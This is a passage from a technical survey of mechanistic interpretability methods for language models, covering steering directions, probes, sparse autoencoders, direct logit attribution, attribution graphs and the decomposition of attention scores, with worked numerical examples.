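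Adding a vector v to λ raises this score in proportion to v·g. Adding g itself may also change other concepts. In a two-dimensional example, let g = (1, 0), and let the direction that measures capital letters be c = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g raises the gender score by 1, but it also raises the capitals score by 0.6, which makes "King" more likely relative to "king". Adding v = (1, −0.75) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the capitals score unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. In this example, changing gender without changing capitals requires a different direction from the one that measures gender.

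Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions that measure two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently. Gender and language can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They prove that a causal inner product converts the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it, if there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

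To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on an independent one. This narrows the choice without fixing it, and they use the simplest remaining option,

v = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Everything in the formula comes from the weights.

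"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and found that word pairs for the same concept shared a direction in all but one case, the relation between a thing and its parts. Given "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". Adding more of the gender direction moved "queen" to first place and "king" out of the top five. The same direction raised "queen" relative to "king" without affecting "King" relative to "king".

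The perpendicular directions are weaker support for the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that they appear practically everywhere, including places where they should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are nearly perpendicular. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent itself can make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the ordinary geometry, which would explain why researchers who ignore the choice of geometry often get good results anyway.

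The result applies to activations after the last layer. Only a matrix multiplication remains there, so the effect of adding v on any difference between logits follows from algebra. In an earlier layer, later components would respond to the change, and Park, Choe and Veitch do not address those layers. Their method also requires a concept that shows up in the next word, such as "male or female", and has no obvious way to handle a concept like "the user is lying".

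Even at the last layer, the guarantee covers ratios between particular words and not the whole distribution. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that a ratio can stay fixed while both words lose probability to unrelated ones. For example, steering "father" towards "mother" can end up promoting "friend". Their alternative, dual steering, starts from a probe with weights w and moves λ in small steps Δλ that solve

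Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εw,

where ε sets the size of the step, and the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. In tests on a language model and an image-text model, this disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the same direction outright.

The proof behind dual steering assumes that the probe stays accurate on every activation the steering produces. This is a strong assumption, because steering is designed to produce activations unlike those the probe was trained on.

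### Classifier weights and encoding patterns

Hidden layers give a different reason to distrust a probe's weights. Brain-imaging researchers had the same problem when they trained classifiers on recordings from many sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the pattern the signal leaves in the data (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*).

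Let y be a property of the prompt that is 0 or 1, and let n be unrelated activity. One neuron's activation is y + n and a second neuron's is n. A perfect probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second neuron's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second neuron carries no information about y, because the probe uses it to cancel n. The encoding pattern is (1, 0), since changing y from 0 to 1 raises the first neuron's activation by 1 and doesn't change the second's.

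A formula converts one to the other. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to brain recordings and writes it as A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹. This multiplies the weights W by the covariance of the recorded data and divides by the variance of the signal. In the example, the result is (1, 0) as long as y and n are uncorrelated. The correction assumes that the data are a linear mixture of signal and noise, and that the noise is unrelated to the signal.

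The distinction between the probe's weights and the encoding pattern matters for steering. Suppose n is how formal the prompt is, and later layers use the second neuron to set the tone of the reply. Adding the probe's weights would lower that neuron and make the reply less formal, even though formality has nothing to do with y, whereas adding the encoding pattern would not change the tone.

### Why researchers steer with differences in means

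A common way to find a steering vector is to take the average activation over prompts that have a property and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. In the example above, this gives (1, 0) because n has the same average in both groups. For any yes-or-no property, the difference in means is exactly the encoding pattern of the label. A linear classifier, by contrast, adjusts its weights to cancel noise that would make its answers less accurate.

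A difference in means also avoids the conversion problem. Because it is a difference between activations, it rescales when they do and can be added to an activation without first choosing an inner product. In 2026, Park and colleagues found that, even with ordinary addition, mean differences between final vectors often kept unrelated words from gaining probability, although the ranking of those words could still shift.

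These are good reasons to expect a difference in means to steer better than a classifier's weights, but they depend on the two groups of prompts differing only in the property of interest. Suppose 80% of a researcher's harmful prompts mention weapons, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. If the model represents weapons along a separate direction, the difference in means includes 0.6 times that direction. Adding the difference in means to the model's activations would then push the model towards talking about weapons, in addition to any effect of the harmfulness direction. Matched pairs of prompts help prevent this.

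The model must also respond to the direction. The axes that Zhang and colleagues removed from Chameleon, BAGEL and Qwen were all differences in means between text and images. Removing some of them had large, selective effects, but removing the one on BAGEL's understanding route did not, so constructing a direction this way does not guarantee that removing it will have such an effect.

One successful use of a vector does not support every claim about it. Yao and colleagues give the example of an influential study of refusal that used a single difference-in-means vector in two ways. The study added the vector to activations, an intervention that depends on the vector's length, and also removed each activation's component along the vector, which depends only on the line it spans. Both interventions worked, but adding the vector provides evidence about a displacement of a certain size, while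 removing the component provides evidence about a one-dimensional subspace.

### What an autoencoder leaves undetermined

Probes and mean differences require someone to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients x₁, x₂ and so on, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h as

ĥ = b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

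Each dᵢ is a learned direction. Researchers usually use the word "features" for these directions or for their coefficients. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero.

Without the penalty, the features would be arbitrary. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with speech and music. Suppose one feature records the amount of speech in a clip, s, and another the amount of music, m. We could replace these with (s + m)/√2 and (s − m)/√2 and adjust the decoder's directions to match. The new features would rebuild every activation exactly as well as the old ones, so reconstruction error is no basis for choosing between the pairs. The same is true of any other reversible mixture of s and m.

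Sparsity removes most of this freedom. As Yao and colleagues note, the only mixtures that leave the penalty unchanged for every input are those that reorder the features or flip their signs. But the choice it makes among the others depends on the training data:

| Clip | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only (s = 1, m = 0) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both equally (s = 1, m = 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

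The penalty favours separate features for speech and music if most clips contain only one of them, and mixed features if the two usually occur together in equal amounts. The network is the same in both cases, and its later layers may well use speech and music separately. So the penalty selects features that describe the data compactly, which need not be the ones the network uses in its computation.

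Neither a low training loss nor readable features prove that an autoencoder has found the variables the model uses. Joshi and colleagues write that several sparse solutions can reach similar losses. They also cite evidence that automatically written descriptions of features can score highly even when the underlying structure is random.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took features from larger autoencoders and inserted them into smaller ones trained on the same activations. Some could replace features the smaller autoencoder already had, while others improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed.

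Training a bigger autoencoder does not necessarily produce more basic features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many of the original features broke down into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a smaller autoencoder omits features and a larger one combines simpler features into one, no size gives the definitive list.

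### Identifying features from pairs

Single activations don't provide enough information to identify features. Sparse shift autoencoders, an example Joshi and colleagues discuss, also use pairs of prompts that differ in one or more concepts. They model the shift between the two activation vectors (their difference) instead of modeling each vector separately. The researcher doesn't need to label the concepts that changed or know how many there were.

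Suppose that the activations for two texts differ by (1, 0) when only the sentiment changes and by (0, 1) when only the topic changes. A sparse description of these shifts has to use the two axes as its features, because features that mixed the axes would need to be combined to describe a change in just one concept.

The theory guarantees that the method recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale, if each concept shifts the activations roughly linearly and the pairs include enough different combinations of changes. If sentiment and topic always change together, every shift in the example is a multiple of (1, 1), and the method can recover only the combination. Separating them requires pairs in which one concept changes without the other. A researcher can check whether the data include such pairs before relying on the features, which is an advantage over assuming that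 sparsity has picked the right ones.

Even a perfectly identified feature may have no effect on the output. Networks A and B from the previous section have identical activations for every input, so a sparse shift autoencoder would find the same features in both, even though h₁ affects the output only in A.

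## Direct effects computed from a single forward pass

In a transformer, the last step from the components to the output is almost linear, so researchers can calculate each component's direct effect from the unembedding matrix and the activations of one forward pass. Extending this to earlier layers requires holding fixed some parts of the network that would actually respond to a change.

### Splitting a logit difference

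The final residual stream r is the sum of the token's vector and every component's output, r = c₁ + c₂ + …. GPT-2 normalises this vector before multiplying it by the unembedding. Its normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear, because σ depends on all the components together. If we keep σ at the value it had during the run, then

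logit("Mary") − logit("John") = c₁·d/σ + c₂·d/σ + … + constant.

Here d is the difference between the unembedding vectors for the two names, adjusted for the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean. The constant comes from the shift. Each term involves only one component. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two dimensions and three components write to it. The model uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The three outputs add up to (7, 1), whose root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. If d = (5, 0), the logit difference is 5 × 7/5 = 7. The three components contribute 6, 0 and 1 to it, which are the first entries of their outputs.

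| Component | Output | Direct logit attribution | Fall in logit difference if removed, with normalisation recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | (6, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| MLP layer | (0, −6) | 0 | 2 |
| Token's vector | (1, 7) | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows the effects that freezing the normalisation hides. Without the head, the stream would be (1, 1), with a root mean square of 1. The logit difference would then be 5, whereas direct logit attribution predicts 1. The MLP layer writes nothing along d, but it cancels most of the second entry of the token's vector. Without the MLP layer, the stream would be (7, 7), and dividing by 7 instead of 5 would lower the logit difference from 7 to 5.

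Direct logit attribution therefore identifies a direct effect exactly if we hold the normalisation fixed along with the other components. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, let the normalisation respond. They define the direct effect of a component c as

LN(r)·W − LN(r − c)·W,

where LN is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding. They compared this with direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. On average the two differed by 49% of the average size of the direct effect (with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%).

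Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 by replacing σ with a constant, one layer at a time, and retraining briefly after each replacement. The gap is zero in the resulting models, which predict text only slightly worse than before. But the exact attributions describe the retrained models, which may not work in quite the same way as the originals.

A simpler remedy is to recompute the final normalisation from the altered residual stream. This is strictly speaking an intervention, but it takes only one normalisation and one matrix product per component, so there is little reason to use the frozen normalisation when the size of an effect matters.

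Freezing the normalisation may be good enough for finding the important components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. It compared scores from the unembedding with direct effects measured by path patching, which recomputes the normalisation. The results were largely similar and differed mainly in magnitude.

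### What the terms compare

Direct logit attribution compares a component's actual output c with an output of zero. Patching usually compares it with the component's output c′ on another prompt. The direct effect is then (c − c′)·d/σ, which requires a second forward pass but no intervention. For example, a head that favours "Mary" over "John" by the same amount on every prompt has a large attribution relative to zero but none relative to another prompt.

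*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports a head like this in GELU-4L, a small language model. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", a head in the first layer had a high score on the difference between "bottom" and "top". The score did not change when the researchers gave the head unrelated text as input, so it did not depend on the content of the prompt.

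The paper traces such scores to later heads that erase what earlier heads wrote. If an early head adds 3 to a logit difference and a later head cancels it with −3, both appear near the top of a list of attributions, although together they contribute nothing. Each score correctly measures one head's direct effect with the other held fixed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the early head helped produce the answer.

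### Tracing contributions back through attention

To give credit to components that work through others, we can take a name mover's output and ask what it was made from. At position i, a head outputs

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ M,

where xⱼ is the normalised stream at position j, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, and M is the head's output-value matrix. If we freeze the attention weights and the normalisation, this is linear in xⱼ. Since xⱼ is itself a sum of earlier outputs, the head's output splits into one term for each component that wrote to position j.

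Freezing αᵢⱼ leaves out every influence on where the head attends. This omission is serious for the name movers, because the four heads that steer them away from "John" act by changing the name movers' attention.

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) apply this splitting repeatedly to build a graph of a prediction from one forward pass. They start with the final stream at the last position, score each vector that feeds into it, and keep those that score above a threshold. They repeat this for the streams those vectors came from until they reach the input. They hold attention weights at their recorded values, treat LayerNorm as a linear operation, and count each MLP layer's output as a single vector.

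The score measures how close a vector is to the sum it feeds. If y = z₁ + z₂ + …, the proximity of zⱼ to y is

max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all the vectors turns this into a share. For example, let z₁ = (3, 0), z₂ = (1, 2) and z₃ = (0, −1), so that y = (4, 1) and ‖y‖ = 5. The distances from y are 2, 4 and 6, which gives proximities of 3, 1 and 0 and shares of 75%, 25% and 0%.

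On the indirect object task, the graphs consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included some heads active on almost every prompt, such as those that attend to the previous token. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. Their method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

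Ferrando and Voita also point out that their method, unlike patching, needs no contrasting prompt. For the greater-than task, earlier researchers had used a contrast in which the starting year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads mattered there as in the original task, because the model still has to compare years to rule out "00", even though nearly every other ending is valid. With "00" as the contrast, the heads that make the comparison did stand out.

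The shares do not estimate the effect of any particular intervention. In the numerical example, z₃ gets a share of zero even though removing it would change y. A vector can also make up most of a stream without affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John". The shares also have no sign, so a head that suppresses the right answer can get the same share as one that promotes it. They are better suited to finding candidate components than to determining what those components do.

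### Dividing up a neuron's output

Tracing effects back through an MLP layer in more detail means dividing each neuron's output among the components that fed it. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They treat an activation function as its input multiplied by a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Holding the gate fixed makes the neuron's output linear in its input.

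*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule. It splits the stream into parts, such as one per input token, and tracks each part through the remaining layers while keeping the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations at their recorded values. It divides each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax, so a part that contributes a to the neuron's input gets a share proportional to eᵃ.

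The two rules can give quite different answers. Suppose one head adds 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another subtracts 1, so the neuron outputs 2.

| Head | Contribution to input | Credit with frozen gate | Credit in DePass | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites the neuron | 3 | 3 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Inhibits the neuron | −1 | −1 | 0.04 | −1 |

The credits sum to exactly 2 under both rules. Any rule whose shares sum to one would achieve this exact reconstruction, though Hong and colleagues present it as a guarantee of faithfulness. In this example, DePass gives slight positive credit to a head that lowered the neuron's output. The frozen-gate rule gives that head's effect the correct sign but overstates the effect of the exciting head, because removing the exciting head would close the gate.

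The better evidence for DePass comes from removing what it ranks highly. Hong and colleagues gave models factual questions together with false statements, which cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat on one benchmark from 57.5% to 10.2%. They then trained a probe for truthfulness and used DePass to find which tokens had pushed the activations in the untruthful direction. Masking those tokens raised accuracy to 43.1%. Masking the tokens chosen by an earlier method, which applies a probe to each token's own activations, raised it to 25.7%.

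On a second benchmark, the earlier method did better than DePass for both Qwen2 models tested. In another experiment, zeroing the heads and neurons that DePass ranked highest in Llama-2-7B-chat reduced accuracy more than zeroing those chosen by a gradient-based score. These results support DePass's rankings, at least for some models, but they do not show that a component with twice the credit has twice the effect.

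### Explaining where a head attends

Information flow routes and DePass both take attention weights as given. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that also assigns components credit for the weights. A head computes its attention score for an earlier position by multiplying a query from the current position by a key from the earlier one. If we hold the query fixed, the score is a sum over the components that wrote to the earlier position. Holding the key fixed gives a similar sum over the components that wrote to the current position.

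UNPACK starts with the direct logit attributions and works backwards. In its fuller versions, it divides a head's credit equally among the queries, the keys and the values (the information the head copies). It treats an MLP layer in much the same way, with a neuron's input weights acting as a key and its output weights as a value. It holds the normalisation scale at its recorded value and continues until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

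Chen and colleagues tried six configurations on 100 indirect object sentences with GPT-2 small. The best gave the most credit to the indirect object on 97% of the sentences, and the others did so on 1% to 64%. Much of the difference came from a marker at the start of the text that absorbed credit in several configurations. When the marker was excluded, the three configurations that trace queries, keys and values scored 98% or 99%, and the three that trace only keys scored 38% to 58%.

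Ranking the indirect object first is an easy test, because the model's answer is a copy of that name and detecting the copying is enough to pass it. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the second mention of the repeated name, which should cause the model to suppress that name. In control sentences with three different names, the name in this position received 23.9 units of credit for predicting itself. When it repeated an earlier name, it received only 7.3, about as much as it received for predicting an unrelated name (8.7). The first mention still received 22.2.

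This is good evidence that the method detects suppression as well as copying. UNPACK also recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described, including the one from the four steering heads to the name movers' queries. But to find them, Chen and colleagues had to look at queries, keys or values separately, as the known circuit suggested. In the combined rankings, MLP layers and early heads accumulate a lot of credit because many paths run through them.

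The credit does not measure the size of an effect. Nothing in the network justifies dividing it equally among queries, keys and values. If a change alters both a query and a key, the score also changes by the product of the two alterations, which cannot be attributed to either alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reveals what a model computed on an input, not what it would compute under perturbation.

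### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid dividing up MLP neurons by replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder. A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In their version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

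Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back into the substitute model as constants and freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators. The substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because the constants guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

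An attribution graph is a map of this substitute. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is the total strength of the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If we set s to zero in the substitute and hold the other features fixed, the input to t falls by exactly the value of the edge. The edge is therefore a direct effect of one feature on another, and the substitute identifies it without any experiment.

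One of the paper's examples shows a limitation of freezing attention. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

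Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the edges hold in the original model by perturbing features in that model and comparing the changes in other features and in the output with the graph's predictions. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. This supports the main links in their graphs and the direction in which they act, but it is weaker evidence than quantitative agreement would be.

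*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used such graphs to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before writing the word that follows. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant", which feed into features that promote "an". Setting planning features like these to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made it much better on sentences it had got wrong.

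They then repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. The effects were much smaller, and strengthening the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. The planning features therefore work largely through the features that promote "an". A direct logit attribution for "accountant" would have missed most of its influence, but the graph showed that influence passing through the "an" features.

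### Testing edges on long conversations

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a whole turn, because a graph with separate features for every token becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. They compared these with ordinary sparse autoencoders and with a hybrid of the two. The edges in their graphs are gradient estimates in Qwen-2.5-7B, not exact terms in a substitute model.

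They built graphs for 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, and measured the change in the target feature's input. They made 36,000 interventions in total across three types of autoencoder.

The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time, and at least 95% in every graph. Edge size also correlated with the size of the change, but less strongly in longer conversations. Der and colleagues suggest that longer sequences accumulate more of the nonlinear effects that a gradient misses. Turn-averaged features had the weakest correlations of the three.

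These correlations may understate how accurate the edges are. An edge's value depends partly on how active the source feature was, but the test adds the same amount to every source feature. Even in a linear network, a very active feature would have a larger edge without producing a larger change in this test. But the test covered only the strongest edges, where getting the sign right is probably easiest.

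### Testing graphs on an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image in four steps. They replaced MLP layers with transcoders in the part of the network that processes text and image separately. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they froze attention weights and normalisation denominators. Each graph breaks down the input to one feature at one step. For image features, other features account for only 46% of that input after pruning, and error terms for another 30%.

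In these graphs, the text's share of influence falls from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. If the graphs are right, interventions on text features should work only early on. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. The labellers did not know which images came from an intervention.

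Another experiment compared the graphs directly with correlational methods. The model tends to give familiar objects their usual colour, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red along with three other features, and varied how they picked those three. They generated 240 images for each choice.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
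|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and three that most often fire with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. Its features destroyed fewer objects, which suggests that they were more specific to the colour. This gain is modest, given that each graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end processor, while co-activation needs only recorded activations.

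The interventions multiplied each feature's activity by −80. Such a large change takes the network far from the state in which Mazur and colleagues recorded its attention weights and normalisation. The experiment therefore shows that the graph was useful for choosing features to suppress, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of individual edges.

### Direct attribution against patching in reward models

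Direct attributions and patching effects can differ even when both are correct. Suppose an early component E writes 1 to the stream, and a later component L reads this and writes 10 times as much. The output is their sum, 11, and the direct effects are 1 for E and 10 for L. If we set E to zero, L also falls to zero, so the output drops by 11. Setting L to zero lowers the output by only 10, so E has the larger total effect despite its smaller direct effect.

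In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the two rankings in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model replaces the unembedding with a single vector w, so the reward is w·h plus a constant, where h is the final stream after normalisation. Once we fold the normalisation into w, the reward splits into one term per component, as a logit does.

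Nadaf studied two 32-layer models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and treated each layer's attention and MLP parts as separate components, giving 64 per model. Nadaf calculated each component's direct attribution, then patched the component by replacing its activations on the better of two answers with those from the worse one. Attribution took about 10 seconds for a pair of answers, while patching all 64 components took about half an hour. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the direct attributions and the patching effects, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite rankings.

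| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

On helpfulness, Skywork's last three MLP layers had the highest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward), but its first two MLP layers (30.31 and 11.53) and first attention layer (6.09) had the largest patching effects. On correctness, attention layers in the middle of the model had the largest patching effects.

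Each figure in the table comes from a single pair of answers, so the averages are rough. The pattern for helpfulness is what we would expect from the example with E and L. Patching the first layers can change nearly every term in the sum, although their own terms are small. The last layers write the reward almost directly and have little computation after them to influence. Direct attribution shows which layers write the score into the final stream, while the total effect shows which layers would change the score if they were altered.

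This doesn't explain why the late MLP layers had patching effects near zero. Nadaf attributes these small effects to parallel paths that compensate when a late layer changes. But only the normalisation and the vector w come after the last MLP layer, so no later component can compensate for a change there, and the layer's total effect should be close to its direct effect.

The two measures may use different reference points. An attribution compares a layer's output with zero, and Nadaf's patches compare it with the layer's output on the worse answer. If the last MLP layer raises the reward by about the same amount for both answers, it has a large attribution and almost no patching effect. Subtracting its attribution on one answer from its attribution on the other would give a fairer comparison and still take only two forward passes.

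## Causal claims derived from the weights

Most of the methods above hold attention weights at their recorded values, so they can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. The head's weight matrices specify how it computes attention from the residual stream, so a researcher can use them with one forward pass to trace the head's attention to a token back to the components that produced it. In very small models, researchers can also use the weights to prove claims that hold for every possible input.

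### Splitting an attention score

A head calculates a score for each token it could attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Let x be the normalised stream at the position that attends (the destination), and y the normalised stream at a token it might attend to (the source). Up to a constant scale factor,

score = xᵀΩy,

where Ω, the query-key matrix, is the product of the head's query and key weights. The formula is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x for a fixed y and linear in y for a fixed x.

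In GPT-2 small, Ω has 768 rows and columns, but each head compares tokens in only 64 dimensions. A singular value decomposition therefore writes Ω as a sum of at most 64 terms,

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term matches a direction uₖ at the destination with a direction vₖ at the source, and σₖ sets the strength of the match. Since x is itself the sum of the outputs oᵢ of all upstream components,

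score = Σᵢ Σₖ (oᵢ·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·y).

Every term involves one component and one direction. The terms add up exactly to the score if we hold the normalisation scale at its recorded value, and we can split y in the same way.

Many models also add constants to the queries and keys or rotate them according to position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues show in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) how to absorb both changes into x and y, so one Ω per head is still enough. Their proof requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, which held in the models they checked.

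An exact split of the score does not by itself explain the attention weight. Suppose a head at the end of a sentence can attend to "Mary" or "John", and two upstream components, A and B, both write to its position.

| Contribution | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| A, along u₁ | 4 | 0 |
| B, along u₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

The softmax gives "Mary" an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or 98%. Without A, both names would score 1 and the weight would be 50%. B supplies a fifth of the score for "Mary", but without it the scores would be 4 and 0 and the weight would still be 98%, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

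*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of sparse autoencoder features, one at the destination and one at the source. This fills a gap in attribution graphs, which freeze attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph showed only that the name came from its first mention. The feature pairs suggest that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a list of pairs does not directly explain how tokens compete, and that they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

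### Why use singular vectors

We could split the score exactly along any set of directions that spans the head's 64 dimensions. The argument for singular vectors is that a few of them often account for most of the score. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. After setting aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, they typically had 20 or fewer terms left, and often just two or three.

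Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) offer an explanation in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its single head had to attend when one particular feature was present at the destination and another at the source. After training, Ω had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

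They also prove a version of this result. For a head trained to detect one pair of features x₁ and y₁, the singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁,

where Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features at the destination and the source are spread over the space. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly. In the toy model, when the spread was about as uneven as their estimates for GPT-2, the cosine similarity still averaged above 0.75.

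Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers could test only a consequence of the theory, that a few singular vectors should account for each attention decision. In Pythia-160M, an open language model about the size of GPT-2 small, one to four singular vectors were usually enough to account for a decision in the heads they studied. This pattern emerged during training and disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random. The result supports the theory but does not show that any given singular vector is a feature. The theory is also less informative about heads that respond to more features than they have dimensions, since some features must then share a direction.

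The weights alone show which directions a head could respond to. *Talking Heads* (2024) found channels along such directions in the weights, connecting heads several layers apart. But Franco and Crovella found that which singular vectors are relevant depends on the input, so identifying the ones a head used on a particular prompt also requires that prompt's activations.

### Attention-causal communication

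Even when only a few directions are singled out, many components write along them. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the components that matter for where an attention head attends. Their poster on the paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to a given token if those components had not written to that subspace.

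The ACC method replaces the softmax with a linear stand-in called relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. It first picks the fewest singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention, then the fewest components that account for it within the subspace those vectors span.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues' successor, ACC++, chooses components and directions together and uses the real softmax:

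1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight between them.
2. Project every upstream component's output at the destination onto every direction uₖ. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 9,000 of them.
3. Rank the candidates by integrated gradients, which here averages the slope of the softmax as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values.
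4. Remove the top candidate, recompute the softmax over all the source tokens, and repeat with the next one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

In the example with "Mary" and "John", integrated gradients assigns 0.48 to A, the whole difference between weights of 98% and 50%, and zero to B.

ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the source side with the directions vₖ. To remove a candidate on this side, it removes what a component wrote along vₖ at every source token, because all the source tokens compete in the softmax.

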